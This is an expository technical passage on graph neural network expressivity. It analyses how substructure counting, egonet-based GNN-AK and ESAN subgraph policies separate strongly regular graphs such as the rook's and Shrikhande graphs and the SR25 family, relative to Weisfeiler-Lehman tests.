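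In a strongly regular graph, however, all edges start with the same colour, and the endpoints of each edge have degree k and share λ neighbours. All edges therefore get the same new colour, so the test cannot distinguish two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. An earlier test by Liu and colleagues, which Barceló and colleagues prove is weaker than theirs, recolours a vertex using its neighbours and the edges between them. It cannot distinguish these graphs either, since every vertex has kλ/2 edges between its neighbours.

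*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists triangle counts per edge as one kind of information that can make a network more expressive than 1-WL. These counts add nothing on strongly regular graphs, because every edge lies in the same number of triangles, λ.

### Graph Substructure Networks

A simple way to use such counts is to compute them in advance and give them to a message-passing network as extra input. Bouritsas, Frasca and colleagues did this in *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting* and called the resulting model a Graph Substructure Network (GSN).

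The designer first chooses a set of small connected patterns, such as cliques or cycles up to some size. For each pattern, a program finds all its copies in the graph and counts how often each vertex takes part. It keeps separate counts for the different roles in a pattern. A path on three vertices has two roles, end and middle, while all four vertices of a 4-clique have the same role. The counts for a vertex v form a vector x(v), which the network uses in every layer:

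new h(v) = φ( h(v), Σ M( h(v), h(u), x(v), x(u) ) ),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v, and training determines φ and M. A second version attaches the counts to edges, so that M receives h(v), h(u) and a vector x(u, v), which records how often the edge takes each role in a pattern.

With the 4-clique as the only pattern, x(v) is 2 at every vertex of the rook's graph and 0 at every vertex of the Shrikhande graph. The sums over all vertices are 32 and 0, so the network can separate the two graphs before it passes any messages. Each edge is in one 4-clique in the rook's graph and in none in the Shrikhande graph, because the two common neighbours of adjacent vertices are themselves adjacent in the rook's graph but not in the Shrikhande graph.

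Edge counts contain at least as much information as vertex counts. In a 4-clique, each vertex has three edges, so adding up the counts on all edges at v gives three times the vertex count q(v). In the rook's graph, v has six edges with a count of 1 each, so the sum is 6 = 3 · 2. Bouritsas and colleagues prove in the same way that, for any pattern, the edge version can recover everything the vertex version uses.

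A GSN separates every pair of graphs that 1-WL separates, since it can ignore the counts. It separates more pairs if it counts a pattern that 1-WL cannot. When copies need not be induced, 1-WL cannot count any connected pattern except stars (a centre with any number of leaves). For induced copies, *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025) notes that 1-WL networks cannot count any pattern with three or more vertices. Patterns need at least four vertices to separate strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, because 3-WL can count all smaller ones.

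A GSN with 4-cliques distinguishes the 16-vertex pair, but 3-WL does not. The blog post by X reports finding no pair that 3-WL distinguishes and a GSN does not, but leaves open whether one exists. A 20-cycle and a graph made of two disjoint 10-cycles are such a pair for any GSN whose patterns have at most nine vertices, so 3-WL and a GSN with 4-cliques are incomparable in strength.

### Plain cycles and induced cycles

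Counting all cycles of up to seven vertices would not have separated any strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. 3-WL can count these cycles, so the graphs have the same total number of each length. The counts at each vertex also agree, because 2-FWL gives every vertex of both graphs the same colour, and this colour determines how many cycles of each length up to seven pass through the vertex. A GSN given these counts therefore starts with the same vector at every vertex of both graphs. All vertices also have the same number of neighbours, so their vectors stay equal in every layer, as in an ordinary message-passing network. Counting these cycles at each edge does not separate the graphs either.

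For this reason, Bouritsas and colleagues counted induced copies in their test on strongly regular graphs. An induced cycle has no chords, which are edges between vertices that are not next to each other on the cycle. The 4-cycle is the smallest cycle for which this restriction matters.

Take a vertex v in either 16-vertex graph. Any of the other 15 vertices w can be the opposite corner of a 4-cycle through v, and since v and w have exactly two common neighbours, each choice gives one cycle. Of these 15 cycles, 6 have a chord from v to w, one for each neighbour w of v. Another way to have a chord is for the other two corners, a and b, to be adjacent. There are 6 such cycles, because the neighbourhood graph of v has 6 edges ab, and a and b have just one common neighbour besides v. A cycle with both chords is a 4-clique, and each 4-clique that contains v accounts for three of these cycles.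 Subtracting the two groups of 6 removes them twice, so one must add them back once:

induced 4-cycles through v = 15 − 6 − 6 + 3q(v) = 3 + 3q(v).

Each vertex lies on 9 induced 4-cycles in the rook's graph and 3 in the Shrikhande graph. Both graphs have 16 vertices and each cycle contains four of them, so the totals are 16 · 9/4 = 36 and 16 · 3/4 = 12.

For other strongly regular graphs, the constant becomes (n − k − 1)μ(μ − 1)/2 − kλ(λ − 1)/2, but the term 3q(v) stays the same. Counting induced 4-cycles therefore gives exactly the same information as counting 4-cliques, even though most of an induced 4-cycle's usefulness seems to come from its opposite corner, which lies outside the egonet.

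Patterns on four vertices add only one number to what 3-WL can count, the number of 4-cliques. 3-WL can count copies of every other four-vertex pattern if the copies need not be induced, and the induced counts follow from these and the number of 4-cliques by addition and subtraction. Counting in the complement adds nothing more. The rook's graph has 24 sets of four vertices with no edges between them, one for each way of placing four rooks that do not attack each other. The Shrikhande graph has 16, and the difference of 8 is again the difference in 4-cliques. Any information beyond the number of 4-cliques must come from patterns with five or more vertices.

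### The test on strongly regular families

Bouritsas and colleagues tested GSNs on seven families of strongly regular graphs with 16 to 35 vertices, including the 16-vertex pair and the fifteen graphs on 25 vertices. They counted one kind of pattern at a time (induced cycles, induced paths or cliques) and gradually increased the maximum pattern size. With a maximum size of 6, for example, the network used the counts of all patterns of that kind with up to six vertices.

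Each network had two layers of width 64 with random weights and was not trained. Two graphs counted as separated when the distance between a network's outputs for them exceeded a small threshold. This tests whether the counts contain a difference that a network can pass on to its output, but not whether a network would learn to use that difference in training.

| Network | Pairs left tied |
|---|---|
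| Equivalent to 1-WL, no counts | all |
| Equivalent to 2-FWL, no counts | all |
| Induced cycles up to size 6, on edges | none |
| Induced paths up to size 6, on edges | none |
| Counts on vertices instead of edges | a few |
| Cliques | no further improvement beyond a certain size |

The number of ties fell quickly as the patterns grew. The paper plots the shares for intermediate sizes on a logarithmic scale but does not list them. The two networks without counts had a 100% failure rate, which agrees with the theory and suggests that rounding errors were too small to make tied graphs look different.

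The paper gives the number of pairs as about 7 × 10⁷, which is roughly ten times too high, so the exponent should probably be 6. The family sizes it lists give 7,451,359 pairs with the same parameters, of which 7,424,731 come from the 3,854 graphs with parameters (35, 16, 6, 8). Comparing the two families on 35 vertices with each other too would only raise the total to 8,326,217. If the data file had only the 227 graphs listed for (35, 18, 9, 9), the test left out 3,627 graphs of that family.

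Bouritsas and colleagues suggest that cliques stopped helping because the largest clique in their data may have five vertices, but this cannot be true of all seven families. One of the four graphs with parameters (28, 12, 6, 4) has as its vertices the 28 pairs that can be chosen from eight points, with two pairs adjacent when they share a point. The seven pairs that contain a given point form a clique of seven vertices.

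The explanation does hold for the (35, 16, 6, 8) family, which accounts for 99.6% of the pairs in the test. Delsarte's bound states that a clique in a strongly regular graph has at most 1 + k/|s| vertices, where s is the negative eigenvalue. In this family, the eigenvalues other than 16 are 2 and −4, so no clique has more than 1 + 16/4 = 5 vertices. A network that already has the counts of 4-cliques and 5-cliques therefore gains nothing from counting larger cliques in these graphs.

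Of the three kinds of pattern, only cliques test the egonets alone, so the success of cycles and paths does not show that egonets are enough to separate these graphs. A clique that contains v lies entirely in v's egonet, but an induced cycle with four or more vertices includes at least one vertex that is not adjacent to v. The formula above reduces the count of 4-cycles to what the egonet contains, but no such formula does this for induced cycles on five or six vertices. Cliques left some pairs tied, but an egonet contains more than its cliques, so a better way of reading it might separate those pairs too.

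### The cost of counting

Finding every copy of a k-vertex pattern by checking all sets of k vertices takes time of order nᵏ (here k is the size of the pattern, not the number of neighbours). This was manageable for the largest graphs in the test, which have 35 vertices and therefore 1,623,160 subsets of size six. It is impractical for much larger graphs, although some patterns, including paths and cycles, have faster algorithms. If the size of the pattern is part of the input, deciding whether a graph contains the pattern is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case.

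A GSN does this counting only once, before training. After that, each layer takes time proportional to the number of edges, as in an ordinary message-passing network. PPGN has no counting step, but it needs far more memory and time in every layer. According to the blog post by X, a graph with a million vertices would require a terabyte of memory and 10¹⁸ operations.

Counting cliques takes fewer checks than the general bound suggests, because a program only has to look among each vertex's neighbours. The 16-vertex graphs each have 1,820 sets of four vertices, but only 16 · 20 = 320 sets of three neighbours to check across all vertices. A graph with a million vertices and at most ten neighbours per vertex needs at most 120 million checks, compared with about 4 × 10²² sets of four vertices. A few vertices with very many neighbours can greatly increase the number of checks. A user with 10,000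 contacts in a social network has about 167 billion sets of three neighbours, so a program would need a better method than checking them all.

*Improving Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks using Localization* (Kumar, Das and colleagues, 2023) builds clique counts from simpler counts. The number of triangles through v is the number of edges in v's neighbourhood graph, which 1-WL can always count. Repeating this step inside the neighbourhood graph, by counting the edges among each vertex's neighbours there, gives the triangles among v's neighbours, each of which forms a 4-clique with v. Summing the 4-clique counts over all vertices and dividing by four gives the number in the whole graph, which is 16 · 2/4 = 8 for the rook's graph.

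Kumar and colleagues call this approach fragmentation. They train a network to count triangles and then reuse it to count 4-cliques, and the same step extends counting from k-cliques to (k+1)-cliques. Each step takes the neighbourhood of another vertex within the previous neighbourhood, so 1-WL succeeds only because the procedure has already selected the right subgraph.

One round of the edge-colouring test by Barceló and colleagues, which stops at triangles, takes time of order αm, where m is the number of edges and α is the smallest number of forests into which they can be divided. In most real networks α is small, so the time is close to linear in m. This makes triangle counts more practical on large graphs, but separating the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph still requires a method that goes one step beyond triangles.

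### Who chooses the patterns?

A GSN can only use the patterns its designer picks, so the designer would have to know in advance which kind of structure matters. On the 16-vertex pair, a GSN that uses triangles, or all plain cycles of up to seven vertices, cannot tell the graphs apart, but one that uses 4-cliques can.

Counting every pattern up to some size would avoid the choice, but nobody knows a small size that is always sufficient. For graphs with n vertices, patterns with n − 1 vertices would be enough if the reconstruction conjecture is true. It states that the subgraphs left after deleting each vertex in turn determine any graph with at least three vertices. According to Bouritsas and colleagues, this has been proved only for graphs with up to 11 vertices. Counting patterns with n − 1 vertices would take far too much computation anyway, and Bouritsas and colleagues also expect such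 patterns to cause overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

They reply that people often know which patterns matter in a given field. Cliques correspond to close groups in social networks, and rings of five or six atoms are common in organic molecules. ZINC is a set of 12,000 molecules for which neural networks predict a property related to solubility. Adding cycle counts reduced the average error on ZINC from 0.184 to 0.108, and the error began to fall substantially once the counts included six-vertex cycles.

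Counts of paths and trees distinguish the atoms in these molecules much better than counts of cycles do, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.33. They also let the network fit its training data more closely, according to the blog post by X, but cycles give better predictions for new molecules. This supports choosing patterns for their meaning in the field rather than to separate as many vertices as possible.

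But knowledge of the field did not fully determine which patterns to count. For molecules, Bouritsas and colleagues started from 6-cycles, then tried other sizes, usually from 3 to 12, and both induced and plain copies. On NCI1, another set of molecules, the best edge version used cycles with up to 15 vertices, while the best vertex version used only triangles. Both reached an accuracy of 83.5%, so the result is little help in choosing patterns. Bouritsas and colleagues left finding useful patterns from the data to future work.

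## Fifteen graphs on 25 vertices: running a neural network inside each egonet

A designer can run a neural network on the surroundings of each vertex instead of choosing patterns. *From Stars to Subgraphs* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2021) proposed a general way to do this called GNN-AK, short for "GNN as kernel". In image recognition, a kernel is a small filter that slides across a picture and computes one output per patch. GNN-AK uses a graph neural network as the filter and egonets as the patches. Whether it can separate strongly regular graphs depends on which network runs inside the egonets.

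### How GNN-AK works

In each layer, a message-passing network reads a star around each vertex v, which consists of v, its neighbours and the edges from v to them. It ignores the edges between the neighbours. GNN-AK replaces the star with an egonet, which includes those edges. One layer works as follows:

1. For each vertex v, extract the h-hop egonet, keeping the current vector of every vertex in it.
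2. Run the base encoder, which can be any graph neural network, on this egonet. Each vertex in the egonet gets a vector.
3. Add up or average these vectors, and combine the result with the vector that v itself received. This is the new vector of v.

The next layer repeats the steps with the new vectors. After the last layer, the network pools all the vertex vectors into one output for the graph. The designer therefore chooses both the number of inner layers, which make up the base encoder, and the number of outer layers, which are repetitions of the whole procedure.

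A vertex lies in many egonets and gets a different vector in each. GNN-AK+ extends GNN-AK by also giving each vertex the sum of the vectors it received in other vertices' egonets, which Zhao and colleagues call the context encoding. It also gives the base encoder each vertex's distance from the root, the vertex on which the egonet is centered. GNN-AK+ separates at least as many graphs as GNN-AK.

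The n egonets together are larger than the original graph, so a message-passing encoder needs more time and memory, by a factor of roughly the size of an egonet. For dense graphs, Zhao and colleagues replace the egonet of each vertex v with the vertices visited by a few short random walks from v. They also train on a sample of the egonets, chosen so that every vertex lies in a few of them, and use all the egonets only for the final evaluation.

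### Subgraph-1-WL

The idealised test behind GNN-AK is Subgraph-1-WL. It recolours vertices in rounds, like 1-WL, but by the rule

cₜ₊₁(v) = HASH( egonet of v, coloured by cₜ ),

where HASH gives two coloured egonets the same value exactly when they are isomorphic. Computing such a function is as hard as deciding graph isomorphism, so Zhao and colleagues also define a weaker test, Subgraph-1-WL\*, which compares the egonets with 1-WL. They prove that GNN-AK with a message-passing encoder can match this weaker test if it has enough inner layers and its functions are injective.

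Subgraph-1-WL\* is already stronger than 1-WL. For example, it separates the 6-cycle from two triangles in one round. Every egonet of the 6-cycle is a path on three vertices, every egonet of the two triangles is a triangle, and the degrees differ. (To show that the test never loses anything compared with 1-WL, one has to read the root's colour separately, since the pooled colours do not reveal which vertex is the root. Step 3 does this.)

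Zhao and colleagues measured the gain from using egonets on EXP, a set of 600 pairs of graphs that 1-WL cannot separate. The two graphs in each pair belong to different classes, so a network that gives both the same output classifies 50% of the graphs correctly. Three message-passing networks (GCN, GIN and a variant of PNA) scored 50% on their own and 100% when run inside egonets.

### Why a message-passing encoder gains nothing here

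On strongly regular graphs with the same parameters, this advantage disappears. In the egonet of v, the root has k neighbours. Every other vertex is adjacent to the root and to λ other neighbours of v, so it has degree λ + 1. The first round of 1-WL inside the egonet separates the root from the other vertices. Later rounds split nothing further, because every non-root vertex is adjacent to the root and λ non-root vertices. 1-WL therefore gives one vertex the first colour and k vertices the second, whatever the neighbourhood graph looks like.

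All vertices in all graphs with these parameters therefore get the same new colour. The next outer layer starts with identical colours, just as the first did, so adding more outer layers does not help. The context encoding does not help either, since it adds up the same vectors at every vertex.

Larger egonets do not help either. If μ is positive, any two non-adjacent vertices have a common neighbour, so the 2-hop egonet of every vertex is the whole graph.

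| Vertex | Adjacent to v | Adjacent vertices at distance 1 | Adjacent vertices at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v itself | – | k | 0 |
| at distance 1 from v | yes | λ | k − 1 − λ |
| at distance 2 from v | no | μ | k − μ |

Vertices at the same distance from the root have the same neighbor counts in each group, so 1-WL never splits the three groups. The same holds at radius 3, the default for message-passing encoders in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, because a 3-hop egonet is also the whole graph.

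The failure is an instance of a general limit. *From Relational Pooling to Subgraph GNNs* (2023) recounts that the usual vertex-based subgraph methods cannot separate any graphs that 3-WL cannot. *A Complete Expressiveness Hierarchy for Subgraph GNNs via Subgraph Weisfeiler-Lehman Tests* (2023) places GNN-AK at the GSWL level of such methods with the context encoding and at the PSWL level without it, but neither level can separate strongly regular graphs with the same parameters.

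### What a 3-WL encoder can read

A stronger encoder does not have this limit. 3-WL cannot distinguish the whole rook's graph from the whole Shrikhande graph, but it separates their egonets by counting triangles. Its initial colours already identify which triples of vertices are triangles, while 2-FWL needs one round to count them. The number of triangles in the egonet of v determines q(v), the number of 4-cliques through v, so a 3-WL encoder can compute q(v) from the egonet, which 3-WL cannot do from the whole graph.

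Zhao and colleagues use this pair to prove that Subgraph-1-WL with a 3-WL encoder is "no less powerful" than 3-WL, by which they mean that it separates at least one pair of graphs that 3-WL cannot. It can still fail on pairs that 3-WL separates. With 1-hop egonets, for instance, it cannot distinguish a 20-cycle from two 10-cycles, since every egonet in both graphs is a path on three vertices. Zhao and colleagues also construct pairs that no method can separate using only egonets of radius up to 4.

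Zhao and colleagues also give two conditions that together guarantee that the method tells two graphs apart. No one-to-one matching of the graphs' vertices may pair only vertices with isomorphic egonets, and the encoder must be able to distinguish non-isomorphic egonets. They stated this as a conjecture in the October 2021 version of *From Stars to Subgraphs* and proved it in the revised version. They conclude that an egonet should be large enough to contain a difference between the graphs but no larger, because bigger subgraphs need a more powerful encoder.

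### The SR25 experiment

SR25 consists of the fifteen strongly regular graphs with parameters (25, 12, 5, 6). Each has 150 edges, and each egonet has 13 vertices, 42 edges and 30 + q(v) triangles. Balcilar and colleagues introduced the set as a test for graph neural networks. They gave each network random weights and compared its outputs for all 105 pairs of graphs, counting a pair as tied if the outputs were nearly equal in each of 100 runs. All 105 pairs were tied for each of the eight networks they tried, including PPGN.

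Zhao and colleagues turned SR25 into a classification task with fifteen classes and one graph in each. A network that gives every graph the same output assigns them all to the same class, so it gets one right and scores 1/15, or 6.67%.

| Network | On the whole graph | Inside egonets |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| GIN | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| Variant of PNA | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| PPGN | 6.67% | 100% |

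GIN's accuracy inside egonets also stayed at 6.67% with the context encoding, the distances, or both removed, as expected from the argument above. PPGN failed on the whole graphs but classified all fifteen correctly when run on their egonets.

Its success depended on the radius of the egonets and the number of layers. The scores below are multiples of 1/15, so 26.67% corresponds to four of the 15 graphs.

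| Egonet radius | Outer layers | 1 inner layer | 2 inner layers | 3 inner layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 1 | 26.67% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hop | 2 | 33.33% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hop | 3 | 26.67% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 hops | 1 | 26.67% | 26.67% | 46.67% |
| 2 hops | 2 | 26.67% | 26.67% | 53.33% |
| 2 hops | 3 | 33.33% | 26.67% | 53.33% |

With 1-hop egonets, two inner layers were enough for a perfect score, and so was one outer layer. All vertices still have equal vectors in the first outer layer, so the network can tell the graphs apart there only by the structure of their egonets. The perfect score with one outer layer therefore implies that no two of the fifteen graphs have the same collection of egonets.

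This inference is sound even though the network memorised its answers. Each class contains only one graph, so holding a graph back for testing would leave the network with no example of its class. But PPGN's output does not depend on the order of the vertices, so it cannot put two graphs in different classes unless it computes different outputs for them. The only exception is rounding errors, which can vary with the order in which a file lists the vertices. Plain PPGN could have separated graphs through such errors too, yet it never classified more than one correctly.

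A low score is weaker evidence. A network that classifies eight graphs correctly must produce at least eight different outputs, but it may produce fifteen and score low because it was poorly trained. A perfect score does not show how well the network would classify a graph it had not seen, or whether egonets would separate a larger family.

### Counting triangles would not have been enough

Triangle counts separate the 16-vertex pair, but they cannot explain the 100% because they cannot separate all of SR25. The complement of an srg(25, 12, 5, 6) has the same parameters, so the complement of each graph in SR25 is also in SR25. Every vertex lies in equally many 4-cliques in the graph and in its complement.

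Let v be a vertex with t triangles among its 12 neighbours, so that q(v) = t. Any two adjacent vertices have five common neighbours, so we can count the other triangles in three steps.

- There are 30 edges between neighbours of v. The two ends of each have v as a common neighbour and four others. Over all 30 edges this makes 120, of which 3t are neighbours of v. So 120 − 3t triangles have two corners among the neighbours of v and one among the non-neighbours.
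- There are 72 edges from neighbours to non-neighbours, whose ends have 360 common neighbours in total. The triangles from the first step account for 2(120 − 3t) of these, since each contains two such edges. This leaves 120 + 6t, and hence 60 + 3t triangles with one corner among the neighbours and two among the non-neighbours.
- There are 36 edges between non-neighbours, whose ends have 180 common neighbours in total. Subtracting 60 + 3t leaves 120 − 3t, so there are 40 − t triangles entirely among the non-neighbours.

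The 12 non-neighbours form a graph in which every vertex has degree 6. In any such graph, 12 · 6 · 5/2 = 180 of the 220 triples have one or two edges, so the triangles and the triples with no edges add up to 40. There are therefore t triples of non-neighbours with no edges. In the complement, each of these becomes a triangle whose corners are all adjacent to v, which gives t cliques of four vertices through v.

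Some graphs in SR25 are not isomorphic to their complements. One example comes from a 5 × 5 grid filled with five symbols so that each symbol occurs once in every row and column. Making two cells adjacent when they share a row, a column or a symbol always gives an srg(25, 12, 5, 6). There are two essentially different ways to fill the grid. For one of them, the graph has 15 cliques of five vertices (the rows, the columns and the sets of cells with equal symbols), but its complement has only three, each consisting of five cells, no two of which share a row, column or symbol.

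With one outer layer, a network that uses only the number of triangles in each egonet cannot distinguish this pair, so it classifies at most fourteen graphs correctly. PPGN classified all fifteen correctly, so it must have used other differences between the egonets. One inner layer is enough in principle to count triangles, but the networks with one inner layer classified only four or five graphs correctly. Training may explain part of that shortfall.

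### Why larger egonets did worse

In SR25, each 2-hop egonet is the whole graph, so the base encoder processes the same 25-vertex graph 25 times, once for each root. This explains the 2-hop results, which look odd at first because a 2-hop egonet contains the 1-hop egonet and more.

If the encoder had no information about which vertex was the root, its outputs for all 25 egonets would be identical, and PPGN would fail to distinguish any of the fifteen graphs and score 6.67%. The lowest score for 2-hop egonets was 26.67%, so the network presumably used the distances from the root. The first version of the paper includes these distances in GNN-AK by default and reports the same scores. *Official code for From Stars to Subgraphs* also includes them by default.

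Zhao and colleagues attribute the low scores to PPGN's inability to distinguish larger subgraphs, in line with their advice not to make egonets larger than necessary. This is correct for whole graphs without distances, which 3-WL cannot distinguish. With the distances, however, 3-WL has at least as much information as it gets from the 1-hop egonets. In each round, 2-FWL uses the distances to separate entries whose third vertex w lies outside the 1-hop egonet from the others. Its colours for pairs inside the egonet are therefore at least as fine as if it had run on the egonet alone, though it may need one extra round to pass the distances from single vertices to pairs.

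So the larger subgraphs did not need an encoder stronger than 3-WL. The extra round does not explain the gap either, because PPGN had three inner layers on the 2-hop egonets and still classified at most eight graphs, while two inner layers were enough for all fifteen on the 1-hop egonets. More likely, the task was harder to learn. On a 1-hop egonet, the extraction step has already removed the root's 12 non-neighbours. On a 2-hop egonet, which is the whole graph, the network has to learn to use the distances to separate their contributions from the rest. The third inner layer raised the scores from four graphs to seven or eight, and deeper encoders might have done better, but Zhao and colleagues tried no more than three.

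Their advice about size may still be useful in practice, but not for the reason they give. In SR25, enlarging the subgraphs made the available information harder to use. *From Relational Pooling to Subgraph GNNs* also notes that enlarging the subgraphs does not necessarily make such a test more expressive.

### SR25 without egonets or training

Yang recently found that running 3-WL on line graphs, instead of on the original graphs, also separates all 105 pairs in SR25. The line graph of a graph G has one vertex for each edge of G, and two of its vertices are adjacent when the corresponding edges share an endpoint.

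One round of pair refinement on the line graph is enough to count the 4-cliques in G. Two edges of G that share no endpoint can be connected by up to four other edges, each of which is a common neighbour of the two in the line graph. If all four are present, the endpoints form a 4-clique. Each 4-clique splits into two disjoint edges in three ways, each with two possible orders, so the number of 4-cliques is the number of ordered pairs of disjoint edges with four common neighbours, divided by six. As with egonets, these counts alone cannot account for the 105 separated pairs.

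Yang also tested a neural version without training it, which rules out memorisation. Yang ran the network on each graph with its vertices in their original order and under three random renumberings. Two graphs counted as separated only if their outputs differed by more than the outputs for renumbered copies of the same graph, so that rounding errors could not be mistaken for a real difference. The network separated all 105 pairs. Zhao and colleagues report no such check for PPGN inside egonets.

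Egonets use fewer computational resources than the other approach on these graphs. The table shows how many pairs a PPGN-style network stores for one SR25 graph, and how many combinations of a pair and a third element it processes in each inner layer.

| What the network reads | Pairs stored | Combinations per layer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole graph, once | 625 | 15,625 |
| 25 egonets of radius 1 | 4,225 | 54,925 |
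| 25 egonets of radius 2 | 15,625 | 390,625 |
| The line graph | 22,500 | 3,375,000 |

Zhao and colleagues also had their networks count small patterns in random graphs averaging about 19 vertices. Every message-passing encoder completed the task, but PPGN inside egonets ran out of memory.

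## Deleting a vertex or deleting an edge

A message-passing encoder applied to one egonet per vertex cannot separate strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. Applying PPGN to the egonets can separate them, but it takes much more computation. Another option is to keep the message-passing encoder and change the subgraphs. Deleting one edge at a time separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, but deleting one vertex at a time does not.

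### Bags of subgraphs

Bevilacqua, Frasca and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks*, proposed a framework known as ESAN that replaces a graph with a bag (a multiset) of its subgraphs. A fixed rule, which they call a policy, determines what goes into the bag. They study four policies for a graph with n vertices and m edges:

- vertex deletion, which gives n subgraphs, each missing one vertex;
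- edge deletion, which gives m subgraphs, each missing one edge;
- egonets of a chosen radius, one per vertex;
- the same egonets with a mark on the root.

A deleted vertex stays in the subgraph but loses all its edges. Every subgraph therefore has the same n vertices, and a program can track any vertex across all the subgraphs in the bag.

The simpler of their two networks, DS-GNN, runs the base encoder on each subgraph separately, turns each result into one vector, and combines these vectors in a way that ignores their order. The other network, DSS-GNN, also lets the subgraphs exchange information in every layer. If X(i) holds the vertex vectors in subgraph i and A(i) is its adjacency matrix, a layer computes

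new X(i) = L₁( A(i), X(i) ) + L₂( A, Σ X(j) ),

where L₁ and L₂ are layers of the base encoder, A is the adjacency matrix of the original graph, and the sum runs over all subgraphs j. Setting L₂ to zero gives DS-GNN.

The exchange between subgraphs can make DSS-GNN more expressive than DS-GNN. Suppose the policy makes each edge a separate subgraph. A path on four vertices and a star with three leaves both give three single edges, so DS-GNN cannot distinguish them. DSS-GNN can, because L₂ works on the original graph, where the vertex degrees differ.

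Vertex deletion lets a 1-WL encoder separate some graphs that 1-WL alone cannot, such as a 6-cycle and two disjoint triangles. Deleting a vertex from the 6-cycle leaves a path on five vertices, and deleting one from the two triangles leaves a triangle and a separate edge. Both of the remaining graphs have two vertices of degree 1 and three of degree 2. 1-WL separates them in the second round, because each vertex of degree 1 has a neighbour of degree 2 in the path but a neighbour of degree 1 in the separate edge.

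### Deleting a vertex

Deleting a vertex v from either 16-vertex graph lowers the degree of its six neighbours to 5 and leaves the other nine vertices at degree 6. The first round of 1-WL therefore separates the neighbours from the non-neighbours, with the isolated v in a third class.

The second round doesn't change the classes because, as with 2-hop egonets, the parameters determine how many neighbours each vertex has in each class. In both graphs, each of the 16 subgraphs therefore ends with classes of size 1, 6 and 9. Marking v instead of deleting it gives the same three classes.

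The six former neighbours of the deleted vertex form two triangles in one graph and a 6-cycle in the other. 1-WL does not detect this difference because it only counts neighbours in each class, and in both graphs each of these six vertices has two neighbours within its class.

DSS-GNN also fails to separate the two graphs. Across the bag of subgraphs, each vertex is deleted once, is a neighbour of the deleted vertex six times and is a non-neighbour nine times, so sharing information between subgraphs adds the same vector at every vertex.

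### Deleting an edge

Now delete an edge uv from either graph. The 1-WL encoder needs three rounds.

1. The first round separates u and v, which have degree 5, from the other 14 vertices, which have degree 6.
2. The second round splits these 14 by how many of u and v they are adjacent to. Two are adjacent to both, six to exactly one and six to neither.
3. The third round counts each vertex's neighbours in these classes. The two common neighbours of u and v now get different colours in the two graphs.

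| Neighbours of a common neighbour of u and v | Rook's graph | Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|
| u and v | 2 | 2 |
| the other common neighbour | 1 | 0 |
| vertices adjacent to exactly one of u and v | 0 | 2 |
| vertices adjacent to neither | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

The endpoints of any edge have two common neighbours, which are adjacent in the rook's graph but not in the Shrikhande graph. Each of the 48 edge-deleted subgraphs of one graph therefore differs from all 48 of the other.

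The same argument applies to any strongly regular graph. Two adjacent common neighbours of u and v form a 4-clique with u and v, so the third round determines how many 4-cliques contain the edge uv. Adding these numbers over all edges counts each 4-clique six times, so edge deletion with a 1-WL encoder separates any two strongly regular graphs with the same parameters but different numbers of 4-cliques.

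It can also separate graphs with equally many 4-cliques. One such pair is the SR25 graph built from the 5 × 5 grid of symbols with rows 12345, 21453, 35124, 43512 and 54231, and that graph's complement.

Any two adjacent vertices in either graph have five common neighbours. In the grid graph, two adjacent cells share a row, a column or a symbol. The other three cells with that same row, column or symbol are common neighbours and form a triangle. The remaining two common neighbours are not adjacent to any of these three. Therefore, exactly three of the five common neighbours have two neighbours among the five.

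In the complement, the second cell of the first row and the third cell of the second row have five common neighbours. These form a path on four vertices and one isolated vertex, so only two of them have two neighbours among the five. No edge of the grid graph gives this result, so edge deletion separates the two graphs.

Proposition 3 of Bevilacqua and colleagues shows that DS-GNN with a 1-WL encoder separates any two strongly regular graphs with different parameters, whether its policy is vertex deletion, edge deletion or marked egonets large enough to contain the whole graph. If the parameters are the same, vertex deletion and the marked egonets never separate the graphs, while edge deletion separates some pairs. On strongly regular graphs, the two vertex-based policies are therefore exactly as strong as 3-WL, and edge deletion is strictly stronger. The proposition does not compare the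 policies on other graphs or give the number of pairs that edge deletion fails to separate.

### Why vertex-based methods stop at 3-WL

The failure of vertex deletion follows from a more general theorem. *Understanding and Extending Subgraph GNNs by Rethinking Their Symmetries* (Frasca, Bronstein and colleagues, 2022) proved that 3-WL separates any two graphs that a known vertex-based subgraph method with a 1-WL encoder separates. The theorem covers deleted vertices, marked vertices, and egonets of any radius with or without a mark, and it applies to DS-GNN, DSS-GNN, GNN-AK and several related networks.

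The proof uses third-order invariant graph networks, or 3-IGNs. A 3-IGN stores a vector for every ordered triple of vertices. Its layers alternate between linear maps that do not depend on how the vertices are numbered and simple functions that act on each entry separately. Earlier work showed that 3-IGNs separate exactly the same graphs as 3-WL, so it is enough to show that a 3-IGN can imitate every method on the list.

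A bag with one subgraph per vertex fits into such a network because n adjacency matrices of size n × n make an n × n × n array. The entry at (v, w, x) records whether w and x are adjacent in the subgraph of v. The imitation has three steps:

1. Copy the adjacency matrix of the graph n times, once for each v.
2. Turn each copy into the right subgraph. For vertex deletion, set the entries with w = v or x = v to zero. For marking, add a mark at (v, v, v).
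3. Pass messages. Keep the vector of w in the subgraph of v at position (v, w, w), copy the vector of each x to (v, w, x), erase it if w and x are not adjacent there, and add up what remains over x.

Frasca and colleagues also point out that each subgraph belongs to a vertex, so renumbering the vertices renumbers the subgraphs in the same way. Bevilacqua and colleagues had treated the order of the vertices and the order of the subgraphs as independent. A network that only has to respect the joint renumbering has fewer constraints, so it can compute more functions.

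The bound also follows from the update rule of 2-FWL. The colour of w in the subgraph of v is a colour for the pair (v, w). Inside the subgraph, 1-WL updates it from the colours of (v, x) for the neighbours x of w. The 2-FWL test uses the colours of (v, x) and (x, w) for every x, and the colour of (x, w) shows whether x and w are adjacent. After enough rounds, 2-FWL also finds the distance between any two vertices, so it can work out which edges belong to the egonet of v. It therefore has all the information that 1-WL uses in the subgraphs.

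### Stronger encoders and edge deletion escape the bound

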